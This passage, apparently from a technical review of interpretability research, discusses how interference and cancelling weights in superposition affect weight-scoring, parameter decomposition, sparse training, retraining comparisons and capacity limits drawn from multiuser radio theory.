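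To test whether this pattern was general, Turner and colleagues sampled 1,111 weights across the whole range of effectiveness and measured each one's helpfulness over a billion tokens. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss, the most effective were all helpful, and those in between were a mix of helpful and harmful. In each family of weights, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

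They also removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The full model's loss was about 3.38.

| Share of virtual weights removed | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

Removing weights by raw size did much worse at every level. At 99% removal, which leaves about as many weights as the original model has parameters, even removing weights by effectiveness seriously reduced performance.

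Ablating all 331 million weights one by one would have taken too much compute, so the estimates of helpfulness come from a random sample of 7,765. In this sample, 47.6% of weights were helpful on average and 12.7% were dead, meaning they had no effect. Many weights had an average effect too close to zero for its sign to be certain, because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others. Clearly helpful weights still made up tens of percent of the total.

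The benefit was much more concentrated than these shares suggest. Keeping 90% of the sample's total positive helpfulness would require only 2.43% of the weights, or about 8 million in the full model. Keeping 99% would require 13.6%, or about 45 million, and it is unclear how a model with 2.9 million parameters can have so many helpful weights. These totals add up individual effects, so they don't predict exactly how a model with only those weights would perform.

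### Two position paths that nearly cancel

The feature for line breaks in repetitive code has two position paths that offset each other, so it illustrates the effect of scoring such paths separately. Its 50 strongest activations all occur in blocks of repeated declarations. The largest positive weights come from position, and the strongest negative weights come from whitespace tokens other than the line break. The weight from the line-break token itself is small.

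Effectiveness gives a better explanation. It ranks the whitespace tokens and the line break highest. In the middle of code, attention supplies a similar signal to both, but the negative weights mean that whitespace tokens need more attention input to activate the feature, so it responds to line breaks and mostly ignores other whitespace. An auditor should count these weights as functional, even though they offset a signal as cancelling weights do, because a network with unlimited dimensions would probably need similar weights to distinguish line breaks from other whitespace.

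The position paths are a better candidate for cancellation. Turner and colleagues' regression on 271 texts gave a slope of −0.993 and an r² of 0.912. The sum of the two paths therefore still has roughly a tenth of the variance of either, so the cancellation is incomplete. At its largest, the sum supplies about 30% of what the feature needs to reach its threshold.

To see how the scores would treat these paths, suppose in a simplified example that the feature outputs its input when that input exceeds 1 and outputs 0 otherwise. The direct and attention paths add up to +0.2 at every position. At one position, for example, the direct path contributes +0.8 and the attention path −0.6. All other inputs together contribute 1.2 at a relevant line break and 0.4 at an unrelated token.

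| Change | Output at the line break | Output at the unrelated token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 0 |
| Remove the direct path | 0 | 0 |
| Remove the attention path | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Remove both | 1.2 | 0 |
| Replace both with a constant 0.2 | 1.4 | 0 |

The two paths together supply only a constant, but each looks important when it alone is removed. Removing the direct path makes the feature miss the line break, and removing the attention path makes it respond to the unrelated token. If the feature improves the model's predictions, each path also looks helpful.

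Removing both paths still changes the output from 1.4 to 1.2, because the constant disappears too. The value that replaces a removed component can therefore affect the conclusion. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing a component with whichever constant gives the lowest expected loss. Replacing both paths at once this way would show that their variation with position contributes nothing, but replacing only one would still leave the other's variation uncancelled.

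The real model has a separate direct weight for each of 1,024 positions, and each acts on only one token in a full-length text. Averaging over all tokens therefore divides its score by about a thousand, while the weight from a whitespace token acts wherever that token occurs. The low rank of the position weights therefore doesn't show that effectiveness detected the cancellation. A fair test of the position paths would group all the weights in each path, then remove each group alone and both together.

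### Why individual scores don't add up

The same problem arises whenever several weights affect one quantity. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) gives an approximation for removing several units of a network together. In simplified form, the rise in loss is

Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ

Here δᵢ is the change caused by removing unit *i*, gᵢ is the slope of the loss for that change, and Hᵢⱼ measures how the changes to two units interact. Scoring units one at a time leaves out every term in which *i* and *j* differ. For two paths that cancel, these terms are negative and can outweigh all the others.

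Missing terms can also be positive. Suppose one large path adds 0.8 to a readout that should be zero, and forty small paths cancel it by subtracting 0.02 each. The table shows how much the squared error rises when different paths are removed.

| Removed | Sum of the individual rises | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|
| The large path | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| All forty small paths | 0.016 | 0.64 |
| All 41 paths | 0.656 | 0 |

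Each small path scores 1/1,600 as much as the large path because the score grows with the square of the contribution. An auditor who keeps only high-scoring weights would keep the large path and discard everything that offsets it. The cleaned description would then contain an error that the real network does not make. Cancellation spread over many weights is therefore easy to lose, even though a single cancelling weight of the same total strength would get a high score.

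The pruning results suggest that this didn't happen on a damaging scale in the one-layer model, at least on typical text. Removing 70% of its virtual weights at once (about 232 million) raised the loss by only 0.01. The loss is an average over all text, so it could still hide large errors in rare contexts.

Engineers who prune networks by deleting parameters have met the same difficulty. Yu, Serra and colleagues (2022), in *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon*, argued that large improvements in pruning require accounting for the combined effect of removing several weights. Their approximate method selects weights to remove together and adjusts the ones that remain. An exhaustive search is infeasible because the one-layer transformer alone has about 5.5 × 10¹⁶ pairs of virtual weights, and a search of pairs would still miss the forty small paths.

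An auditor could narrow the search by looking for groups of paths whose contributions to the same target move in opposite directions, as the regression on position did. The auditor could then score each group again after removing its suspected partner. In the three-vector network with a plain linear readout, removing the extra neuron's path normally raises the loss by *q*/12. Once the direct interference is gone, removing the same path lowers the loss by *q*/12, because the path has nothing left to cancel. Removing the functional weight raises the loss by *q*/3 in both cases. A change of sign would be good evidence of cancellation, but no published study appears to have used this test on virtual weights.

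Opposing contributions are common in larger models. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) measured how much each MLP neuron and attention channel raises or lowers the logit of the predicted token. Across 18 models, the contributions against that token were typically seven times as large as the net contribution in its favour. For example, contributions of +8 and −7 leave a net of 1. A single prediction seemed to depend on between 3,000 and 200,000 components when absolute contributions were counted, but only on dozens when components were measured against the net contribution.

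In the model that Oskin studied most closely, 53 components accounted for 90% of the net contribution. Contributions offset each other even more inside the network, where about a dozen upstream components could account for 90% of a neuron's net input, compared with many thousands when Oskin counted absolute values. Oskin attributes most of the opposing activity to carrying information between layers and keeping it organised. Some of it could be interference cancellation, but the totals can't distinguish the two. A score that ignores signs will count all the opposing activity as important, while one that considers only the net effect may hide the cancellation that an auditor wants to find.

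### When other components compensate

In a deep network, self-repair can make an important weight look ineffective, because later layers partly restore the original behaviour after the ablation.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small. The model has to continue "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads contribute much of the signal for the correct name, whose logit is normally 2.57 higher than the other name's. Removing all three changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times the damage predicted from their individual effects.

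Gong and colleagues prove that scores from the intact model can fail to distinguish a fully dormant backup from a component that never matters, because both can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect. Their method therefore measures each head's effect before and after removing the three main heads, using the same variance formula as effectiveness, and ranks the heads by how much that effect grows. It separated the known backups from other heads with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. When they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the result depended on removing those three main heads.

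This method would miss the cancelling path in the three-vector network because the size of that path's effect doesn't grow. Removing the path changes the linear readout by the same amount whether or not the interference is present, and only the sign of its effect on the loss changes. Backups and cancelling weights therefore need different tests.

Compensation may not require anything to switch on. In the True/False task of *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, it came from components that already oppose a signal in the intact model, so removing the signal also releases their opposition. The paper, which covers four language models, describes a component's support for the correct answer as

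support = own + γλ

where λ is the strength of the signal, from 1 in the intact model to −1 when it is reversed, "own" is the support that doesn't depend on this signal, and γ is fixed. If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight. Of 81 candidates, 68 had a reliable γ, and 52 of these were counterweights. The researchers had chosen candidates whose output was related to words for truth or falsehood, so these proportions may not hold for other components.

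Counterweights resemble cancelling weights, but in this experiment they oppose the signal for the correct answer. One neuron in Gemma lowered the margin for the correct answer by 2.1 in the intact model and could raise it by 3.9 when the researchers pushed the signal far past its reversal. A loss-based score on this task would probably rate the neuron as harmful, though it could still be useful elsewhere, for instance by making the model less overconfident. Opposition to another component is therefore not enough to identify interference cancellation.

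This kind of release may not explain every case. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers removed ten retrieval heads (attention heads that retrieve information) from Pythia-410M, one at a time. Heads that normally suppress copied words gradually stopped doing so, which fits the idea of a counterweight. Other heads acted as backups and took over some of the lost work. These backups did not respond in the same way when the researchers cut only their direct connection from the retrieval heads, so their response must depend partly on indirect routes through the network.

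The one-layer transformer mostly avoids this problem because it has no later layer that could respond to the removal of a virtual weight to a logit. In deeper models, a small ablation effect is weaker evidence that the network does not use the weight. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a mathematical model of redundant components, in which removing one may change nothing even though the network uses it.

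### Rare inputs and large models

Every score except raw size depends on the data used to calculate it. The weight in the earlier trigger-phrase example had an average helpfulness of 0.000005, below the cutoff used in the toy experiments. But in the one-layer transformer, that value would be about 270 times the average positive helpfulness per sampled weight, so the weight would rank high. A suitable cutoff can therefore keep a powerful weight that is rarely active, but only if the data includes the input that activates it.

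Attackers can create inputs that the auditor's data lacks. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes networks in which researchers kept one class's direction perpendicular to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then left the inputs for that class unchanged. The attacks used the available overlaps, whether or not those overlaps mattered on ordinary data. An auditor worried about attacks should therefore also calculate the scores on adversarial inputs.

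All of this takes much more memory and computation in large models. For a dictionary of 30 million features, storing one four-byte number for every ordered pair would take about 3.6 petabytes, and Olah and colleagues worry that researchers may eventually need billions of features. ERA and TWERA need less storage than these totals suggest, because only pairs that are active together need an entry. Effectiveness is harder to extend to deep models, because a feature's effect on the logits is fixed in a one-layer model, but in a deep model it passes through later layers and varies with the input.

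Helpfulness takes the most compute to measure because each ablation has to cover enough text to establish whether the average effect is positive. Turner and colleagues used a billion tokens and still measured only about one weight in 43,000. Olah and colleagues suggest measuring loss effects for a small number of weights in a large model and using the results to check scores that take less compute. An auditor could also score only the inputs to a few features, such as those linked to deception. That leaves only 30 million possible connections per feature, but the auditor has to know in advance which features to examine.

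## Learning the separation and comparing training runs

A score can only rank the weights it is applied to. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner and colleagues suspect that a better score wouldn't help much, because too many helpful connections remain when tokens and transcoder features are the units. Several methods instead use training to search for better units or for a network with fewer connections. An auditor can also train the same network twice and check which weights appear both times.

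### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition writes all of a network's weights θ as a sum of components:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each component can have an entry for every weight, so several components can share one weight. The number of components can also exceed the rank of a matrix, which is necessary for each of five features in a plane to have its own component.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Its training loss has three parts:

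- Faithfulness penalises any difference between the sum of the components and the original weights.
- Minimality uses gradients to estimate each component's effect on the current output, keeps only the components with the largest effects, and penalises any change in the output.
- Simplicity penalises components that read or write along many directions.

Without the faithfulness term, training could produce weights that reproduce the network's outputs through a different mechanism. The minimality term pushes weights that the network uses on different inputs into different components.

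On the toy model of superposition, APD should find one component per feature, containing only the weights that write that feature. The components it found pointed in nearly the right direction, with a cosine similarity to the correct weights of 0.998 for 5 features in 2 dimensions and 0.996 for 40 features in 10. But they were too short, at 89% and 94% of the correct length. Braun and colleagues suspect that interference is partly responsible, because components that have to reproduce a noisy output absorb small amounts of each other's weights.

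They also decomposed a network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, and found a component for each function. This result is weaker evidence about superposition than it first seemed. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) cites later work that traced the network's advantage over a simple baseline to its residual connection. The input directions overlap slightly, so this connection leaks each input into other outputs, and the neurons can lower the loss by offsetting the leak. The network therefore probably contained cancelling weights, but the APD experiments did not examine which components held them.

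*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), or SPD, replaces the fixed number of active components with random ablations. Its components are rank-one matrices, each of which reads along one direction and writes along another. A second network estimates the importance *g* of each component for the current input, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies the component by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with importance 1 stays intact, while one with importance 0 may shrink by any amount. The loss penalises changes in the output and also high importances, so a component can have a low importance only if the network works without it.

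Random ablations seldom include the most damaging combination of components. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found that when a decomposition was trained only on random ablations, a deliberate search could find ablations that made the output worse than random. Their successor to SPD, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore includes such a search in training. It also adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than a component's frequency of use, which encourages a component with two unrelated functions to split.

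VPD was applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of 38,912 components, 9,972 remained in use, and about 205 were important at each token position.

| Version of the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 |
| All components | 2.72 |
| Unimportant components shrunk at random | 2.84 |
| Unimportant components removed | 2.94 |

A loss of 2.94 is about what the original model had reached after 12% of its training. The decomposition was also vulnerable to a longer search. The KL divergence from the original output rose from 0.83 with 20 search steps to 40 with 320, so components that VPD rates as unimportant can still change the output drastically in some combinations.

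### Where a cancelling weight would go

None of these studies set out to find cancelling weights in a decomposition, but the training losses suggest that where these weights end up would depend on how the network does the cancelling.

In the earlier readout (1, −0.75), the second entry removes interference from feature 2. VPD could keep this readout as one component or split it into (1, 0) and (0, −0.75). If only feature 2 is active, the two parts contribute 0.6 and −0.6, so shrinking either one changes the output. The undivided readout contributes zero on the same input, so removing it doesn't change the output. The table assumes that each feature is independently active on 2% of inputs.

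| Decomposition | When its parts are important | Important components per input |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.75) | When feature 1 is active | 0.02 |
| (1, 0) and (0, −0.75) | (1, 0) when either feature is active, (0, −0.75) when feature 2 is | 0.06 |

Splitting the readout triples the average number of important components, so training should merge the correction with the function it protects. The resulting description of the network is compact but doesn't separate the two roles, so the auditor would still have to compare the component's reading direction with the feature's signature. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) proposes a version of parameter decomposition grounded in activation space, which may make that comparison easier.

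The result is different when the cancelling path runs through a separate neuron, as in the three-vector network. Bushnaq and colleagues discuss two components that cancel each other. If removing both leaves the output unchanged but removing only one changes it, VPD counts both as important. APD tests only one reduced network for each input, so its loss would allow one that lacks both.

VPD would therefore probably give the neuron's path a separate component in each matrix it passes through. An optional later step groups components that tend to be important on the same inputs. The neuron's path and the weights that write feature 2 into the plane both matter when feature 2 is active, so this step would probably group them together. The auditor would then find the path grouped with the feature that causes the interference, with nothing to connect it to the readout it protects.

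Grouping is less informative for weights that are active almost all the time. In the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one participant was unsure whether VPD could currently separate two circuits that are both active on most tokens, although separating them should lower the training loss. A bias that blocks interference is an extreme case. APD doesn't decompose biases; it puts them all in one component that is always active.

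Cancellation can also be spread over many weights, as in the earlier example where one path added 0.8 to a readout and forty small paths each subtracted 0.02. If VPD rated all forty unimportant, random shrinking would remove about half of their total effect and leave an error of about 0.4, which the loss would penalise. If the forty paths run through forty neurons, one rank-one component can hold all of their output weights, which gives training a simple way to combine the scattered correction.

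Random interference needs different treatment. If 400 inactive circuits each add or subtract 0.02 at random, their sum is typically about 0.4, but a search that removes all the negative contributions can raise it to about 4. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want to count such circuits as important, so when they evaluate a decomposition, they make the search use the same ablations for every input in a batch. It then can't tailor the ablations to the noise on a single input. The search should still find a cancelling component, because removing one does damage whenever the interfering feature is active.

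Decomposition doesn't remove interference between components either. One component's writing direction can overlap with a later component's reading direction, and Turner and colleagues expect the resulting virtual weights to show the same kinds of interference as virtual weights between features.

### Masks that remove whole pairs

Olah and colleagues suggest learning a mask instead. Each virtual weight gets a multiplier *m* between 0 and 1, and training minimises the network's loss plus a small penalty λ for every multiplier that stays at 1. For the two paths from feature 2 in the three-vector network, this total is

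(q/12)(m₁ − m₂)² + λ(m₁ + m₂)

where *q* is again the probability that the feature is active. When both multipliers start at 1, the squared term is zero and stays zero as long as they shrink together. Even a tiny penalty therefore drives both to zero. The functional weight from feature 1 has the total

(q/3)(1 − m)² + λm

which is lowest at m = 1 − 3λ/(2q). With *q* = 0.02 and λ = 0.001, its multiplier settles at about 0.93. The mask keeps the functional weight and deletes the pair.

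VPD and a learned mask should thus disagree about cancelling pairs, and an auditor could use this disagreement to look for them. If VPD rates two paths as important but a mask removes them together without raising the loss, they are candidates for interference and its cancellation. Uncancelled interference would produce a similar disagreement, but removing it alone wouldn't raise the loss. This prediction follows from the two training losses and still needs to be tested on a trained network.

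Sparsely connected cross-layer transcoders apply a mask while the dictionary is training, so that each feature depends on only a few earlier ones. A cancelling pair would use two of these connections and contribute nothing, so training should drop it. The encoder and decoder directions can also move so that fewer corrections are needed. In that case, the missing connections are ones that a sparse replacement doesn't need, and the language model may work differently.

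Transcoders can even learn cancelling weights that the model doesn't have. Bushnaq and colleagues trained some transcoders to reproduce their model's final output while each layer received the errors of the layers before it. The best of these transcoders raised the loss by only 0.32 under those conditions, but with clean inputs they raised it by 1.6 to 2.2. They had learned to compensate for reconstruction errors in earlier layers, which the original model never makes. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in all the conditions tested.

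### Training with few weights from the start

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to interpret. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was non-zero.

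To find the circuit for a task, they learned a mask over the network's nodes, which are neurons, attention channels, and the points where layers read from or write to the residual stream. The mask had to remove as many nodes as possible while keeping the task loss at a target level. They fixed each removed node's activation at its average. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with the same overall loss. The circuit for choosing the right quotation mark at the end of a string had 12 nodes and 9 connections.

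Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, used an automated pipeline built on a language model to test whether individual weights are interpretable over the whole training distribution. They concluded that the weights appear to be. An auditor needs this kind of result more than a circuit for one task, because a weight can have several uses.

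Sparse training gives cancelling weights little chance to develop. A model with a fixed budget of non-zero weights can be made wider, which leaves more room to keep features separate, and each cancelling weight counts against the budget. Forty small cancelling weights would be among the first that the cutoff removes. Finding no cancelling weights in a sparse model therefore would not show whether a dense model has them. Gao and colleagues did not measure interference, and some of the nodes they examined still had more than one meaning, so superposition may have persisted.

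Some behaviour carries over from sparse models to dense ones. One sparse circuit counts nested brackets by averaging a signal over the text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The sparse model did make these mistakes, and so did dense models of similar ability. This suggests that the models share an algorithm, but they could still handle interference differently.

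To explain an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse one beside it with "bridges" that translate between the two sets of activations. They call the results preliminary. The bridges could hide cancellation from an auditor. Each one works like a sparse autoencoder, so it can remove interference during the translation, and the sparse weights would then contain no trace of it. Gao and colleagues also describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and don't expect them to match the most capable models.

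### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

A small circuit with a low loss can still misrepresent how the model works. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then pruned a model on a nonsense task, which was to continue a sentence such as "when rita went to the woods" with "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. The pruned model was more than 95% accurate with about 30 nodes, while the sensible version of the task, choosing "she" or "he", needed about 10.

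Pruning also changed what the remaining parts did. In one circuit, an attention head that had attended strongly to the name in the full model spread its attention evenly over all tokens. Some nodes responded to a person's gender only after pruning.

Another experiment used sentences with two names, where the right pronoun refers to the first. In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by using the second name and predicting the opposite pronoun. Drori repeated the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of these produced the circuit that uses the second name, which fails completely when both people have the same gender. But the full model completed 81% of such sentences correctly.

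The one important difference between Drori's procedure and that of Gao and colleagues is that Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of their average. This gave smaller circuits in Drori's experiments, though one commenter had generally found the opposite. Drori later thought that using averages might have been more faithful. Drori also stresses that the experiments show a flaw in the pruning method and provide little evidence about sparse training itself.

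In another reply, a developer of parameter decomposition offers an explanation that involves cancellation. If a network contains many strong contributions that offset each other, choosing which ones to prune can produce almost any output. For example, four nodes might contribute +2, −2, +1.5 and −1.5 to the word "when", which add up to zero in the full model. Removing the two negative nodes leaves +3.5, so the pruned model confidently predicts a word that the full model would not.

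The commenter proposes the remedy used in VPD, which requires the circuit to keep working when some of the removed nodes are put back, in random or deliberately harmful combinations. In this example, restoring the node with −2 lowers the total from 3.5 to 1.5 and exposes the problem. A learned mask on virtual weights needs the same check. Otherwise it could keep one weight of a cancelling pair because that weight happens to help on the test data, and an auditor would mistake it for a functional weight.

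### What changes when the network is trained again

Retraining a network from a different random start doesn't change its task, but it usually changes how its features are arranged. Olah and colleagues used this to make interference visible by plotting each virtual weight in one copy of their 100-feature model against the same weight in a second copy. The real weights were positive in both copies, while the interference weights were unrelated. With longer training, the real weights agreed perfectly, and the interference weights formed more regular patterns but still didn't agree.

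Olah and colleagues did not look at cancelling weights, but these should also differ between runs, because each one has to match the overlap it offsets. If features 1 and 2 overlap by 0.6 in one run and by −0.3 in the next, a separate path that cancels the interference completely has to contribute −0.6 in the first run and 0.3 in the second.

| Connection | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Functional weight from feature 1 to readout 1 | 1 | 1 |
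| Direct weight from feature 2 to readout 1 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Cancelling path from feature 2 to readout 1 | −0.6 | 0.3 |
| Total from feature 2 to readout 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two paths change from run to run while their total stays at zero. An auditor who compared only the totals would see perfect agreement and no sign of cancellation. To detect it, the auditor has to compare the paths separately. Plotting one against the other over many runs should give a line with slope −1.

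Comparing training runs could also resolve a case that neither the ablation test nor the pattern formula could. In the medical example, the network had to subtract 0.6 times a feature because the data contained a baseline. Any network trained on those data needs the same subtraction, so the total should be −0.6 in every run, whereas a correction for superposition has no such fixed value.

Some cancelling parameters should still recur across training runs. For example, a negative bias that blocks the sum of many small disturbances depends mainly on how many features share the space and how often they are active, so it could be similar in every run. Functional weights may also differ between runs, because a network can often solve the same task in several ways. So agreement between runs is evidence about a weight's role but doesn't define it.

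Two runs are also too few for a large set of weights. In the earlier example with 4,096 features in 256 dimensions, unwanted weights had a typical size of 0.06. Suppose an auditor accepts every weight above 0.12 in both runs as functional. If the unwanted weights are independent and normally distributed, about 0.05% of them will pass, or about 8,700 out of 16.8 million. A third run would reduce this to about 200.

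### Shared arrangements and unmatched features

The comparison fails if both runs learn the same arrangement of features, because the interference then matches too. Olah and colleagues ran into this problem when they designed their model with 128 features. Under some settings, both copies found the same ideal arrangement. Under other settings, each copy settled on one of two very different solutions, which made the plot uninformative.

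Language models may be prone to the same problem because their features are correlated. When Stevinson and colleagues trained separate networks on strongly correlated inputs, the networks arranged their features in nearly the same way. If language models do this too, interference and the weights that cancel it would repeat from run to run and look functional. An auditor could first compare the overlaps between features across runs, and then rely on the comparison of weights only for pairs of features whose overlap has changed.

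Before comparing any weights, the auditor also has to know which feature in one run corresponds to which in the other, because a wrong match makes a functional weight look like interference. The features in a toy model are numbered, so the correspondence is known. In a language model, each run has its own coordinates, so the auditor can't compare directions across runs and would have to match features by when they are active on the same text.

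An extraction method can give different results on the same model when only its random start changes. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed their model from five random starts and matched each component to its closest counterpart. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for writing directions and 0.52 for reading directions, but only 0.28 for the complete rank-one matrices, compared with 0.01 before training. Ordinary transcoders were more consistent, at 0.81, and cross-layer transcoders reached 0.61. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much these figures matter, because a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If an auditor finds a difference between two training runs, it could still come entirely from the extraction method.

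The direct weights from input tokens to output tokens in Turner and colleagues' one-layer transformer don't have the matching problem, because every run has the same vocabulary. Retraining the model also takes little compute. If the large weight from "IN" to "utions" is accidental interference, it should shrink or change sign in most other runs, while a useful weight like the one from "IN" to "T" should remain.

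## Checking the result against capacity limits

After scoring or decomposing the weights, an auditor claims that some carry functions, others cancel interference, and the rest are noise. Capacity theory can sometimes refute such a claim without another experiment, because a layer's size limits how many functions it can carry and how much interference it can cancel.

Simple counting rules out some claims. A readout in a 256-dimensional residual stream has 256 numbers. Passing its own feature at full strength sets one condition on them, and silencing each interfering feature adds another. The readout can therefore silence at most 255 features with unrelated directions, so an audit is wrong if it finds that one readout silences 1,000 of them. Similarly, 4,096 features form about 16.8 million ordered pairs, so a layer with 1,024 neurons cannot have a separate cancelling neuron for each pair.

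### How many users a linear receiver can serve

A receiver usually doesn't need to remove all interference, as long as the signal stays well above what remains. In *Linear Multiuser Receivers*, Tse and Hanly (1999) calculated how many users a channel can serve if each needs a signal-to-interference ratio of β. They assumed random signatures and large numbers of users and dimensions. Each user then occupies a fixed number of dimensions, called its effective bandwidth, which depends only on β and the type of receiver.

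| Receiver | Dimensions per user | Users per dimension, β = 1 | Users per dimension, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched filter | β | 1 | 0.1 |
| Decorrelating | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MMSE | β/(1 + β) | 2 | 1.1 |

The MMSE detector always serves one more user per dimension than the matched filter. This gain is large when β is 10 but small when β is low and the matched filter already serves many users.

These limits assume ample signal power. *A Unified Approach to Energy-Efficient Power Control in Large CDMA Systems* (2007) gives an equation for the MMSE detector that accounts for noise. If every user has a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 and needs β = 10, the MMSE limit falls to 0.55 users per dimension. The corresponding limits are 0.5 for the decorrelating detector and 0.05 for the matched filter.

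Effective bandwidths add up, so an auditor can use them as a budget. Suppose 100 features in a 256-dimensional layer each need a ratio of 10. With MMSE readouts, they occupy about 91 dimensions, which leaves room for 330 features that need a ratio of 1. With matched filters, the first 100 features alone would need 1,000 dimensions. In simulations with 80 users in 128 dimensions, individual users' ratios varied by about 1 decibel (roughly 25%) around the predicted value, so the theory is fairly accurate even at this size.

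The gap between the MMSE and matched filter limits depends on the signatures being random. Tse and Hanly cite a result that the best possible signatures leave the MMSE limit at 1.1 but raise the matched filter's limit to the same value. The interference floor gives the same limit. With F features in d dimensions, the total squared interference at a readout averages at least F/d − 1, which is 0.1 at a load of 1.1. A network that reaches this load may therefore have learned to cancel interference or may just have arranged its features well.

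### Why networks can exceed these loads

The one-layer transformer described earlier has 4,096 transcoder features in 256 dimensions, a load of 16. This doesn't contradict the limits in the table, which apply to users who transmit all the time. If each feature is active with probability *q*, its average interference shrinks by that factor, while its own signal stays just as strong when it is active. Repeating the calculation for a fixed linear readout gives these limits:

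- matched filter: 1/(qβ) features per dimension
- MMSE: 1 + 1/(qβ) features per dimension

When *q* is 1% and β is 10, the limits are 10 and 11 features per dimension. The MMSE detector still gains one feature per dimension, but that is now only a 10% improvement.

A receiver can do much better if it knows which users are active. *Spectral efficiency and optimal medium access control of random access systems* (2008) analyses receivers that build their filters from the active users alone. The limit of 1.1 then applies only to active users, which allows 110 features per dimension at 1% activity. A fixed linear readout can't adapt like this. An audit must be wrong if it finds 50 such features per dimension, all with a ratio of 10 and random directions, and attributes this entirely to linear readouts. Reaching that number would require some nonlinear part of the network to respond to which features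 are present.

In theory, successive decoding also beats the linear limits. Verdú and Shamai (1999), in *Spectral Efficiency of CDMA with Random Spreading*, measured capacity by spectral efficiency, the total bits per dimension that a system can transmit reliably. They showed that a receiver can match the best possible joint decoder if it decodes one user at a time with an MMSE filter and subtracts each decoded signal without error.

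For example, take two users per dimension, each with a signal-to-noise ratio of 100. The first user decoded has a signal-to-interference ratio of about 1. The ratio rises to 9.5 once the receiver has removed half of the users, and to 100 for the last user. Together, the users can transmit about 3.6 bits per dimension, compared with 1 bit if the receiver uses MMSE filters without subtracting decoded users. When there are more users than dimensions, this advantage grows without limit as the signals get stronger.

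The assumption of error-free subtraction is hard to meet. Radio systems approach it with error-correcting codes that spread a message over many symbols, whereas a network layer gets a single activation vector and may pass a wrong estimate on to later layers. Computation is another obstacle. In *CDMA multiuser detection, neural networks, and statistical mechanics*, Tanaka treated detection as a learning problem for a perceptron, a simple neural network, and studied a load of 1.4. At some noise levels the problem had two stable solutions, one good and one poor, and Tanaka expected any practical detector to get stuck in the poor one. A claim can therefore fall within the theoretical capacity and describe something that no practical network does.

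### Storing features and computing with them

A layer can store far more features than it can use in computations. Suppose *k* features are active with strength 1 and have random directions in a layer of width D. They typically disturb the readout of an inactive feature by √(k/D). The chance that this disturbance exceeds 0.5 is roughly e^(−D/(8k)), so the layer can hold about e^(D/(8k)) features before false detections become likely. This number grows exponentially with D.

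Computation grows much more slowly. The earlier construction for packing small circuits into a large network has room for roughly

D²/(z²d²)

circuits, where D is the width of the large network, *d* is the width of each circuit and *z* is the number of circuits active at once. For D = 1,000, d = 4 and z = 3, this is 1,000,000/(9 × 16), or about 6,900 circuits. Three active circuits have up to 12 active neurons, so the table compares this with storing features of which 12 are active.

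| Width of the layer | Features it can store | Circuits it can run |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33,000 | 6,900 |
| 2,000 | 1.1 billion | 28,000 |
| 4,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 111,000 |

The difference arises because circuits have weights as well as activations. The large network has D² weights per layer and each circuit has d². Together, the circuits can't have more weights than the network that contains them. Unlike inactive features, which cause no interference, inactive circuits still pass on noise, as described earlier.

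The limit of 6,900 is optimistic because it leaves out constants and a logarithmic factor. Including the logarithm, which accounts for the circuit with the largest error, reduces the limit to about 1,000. The hand-built network from the earlier experiment had only 557 circuits, and with three of them active the same formula gives a largest error of about 0.7 times the signal. This fits the finding that at least one circuit failed on the first rotation.

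The quadratic limit extends beyond this construction. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a similar limit by counting the tasks a network might have to perform. For example, 1,000 features can be arranged in 1,000! orders, so a network that can be set to produce any of them needs about 8,530 bits in its parameters to record which one it implements. In general, *m* functions of this kind need on the order of *m* log *m* bits, so a layer with *n* neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n of them. The bound holds for any activation function, even if the network makes some mistakes.

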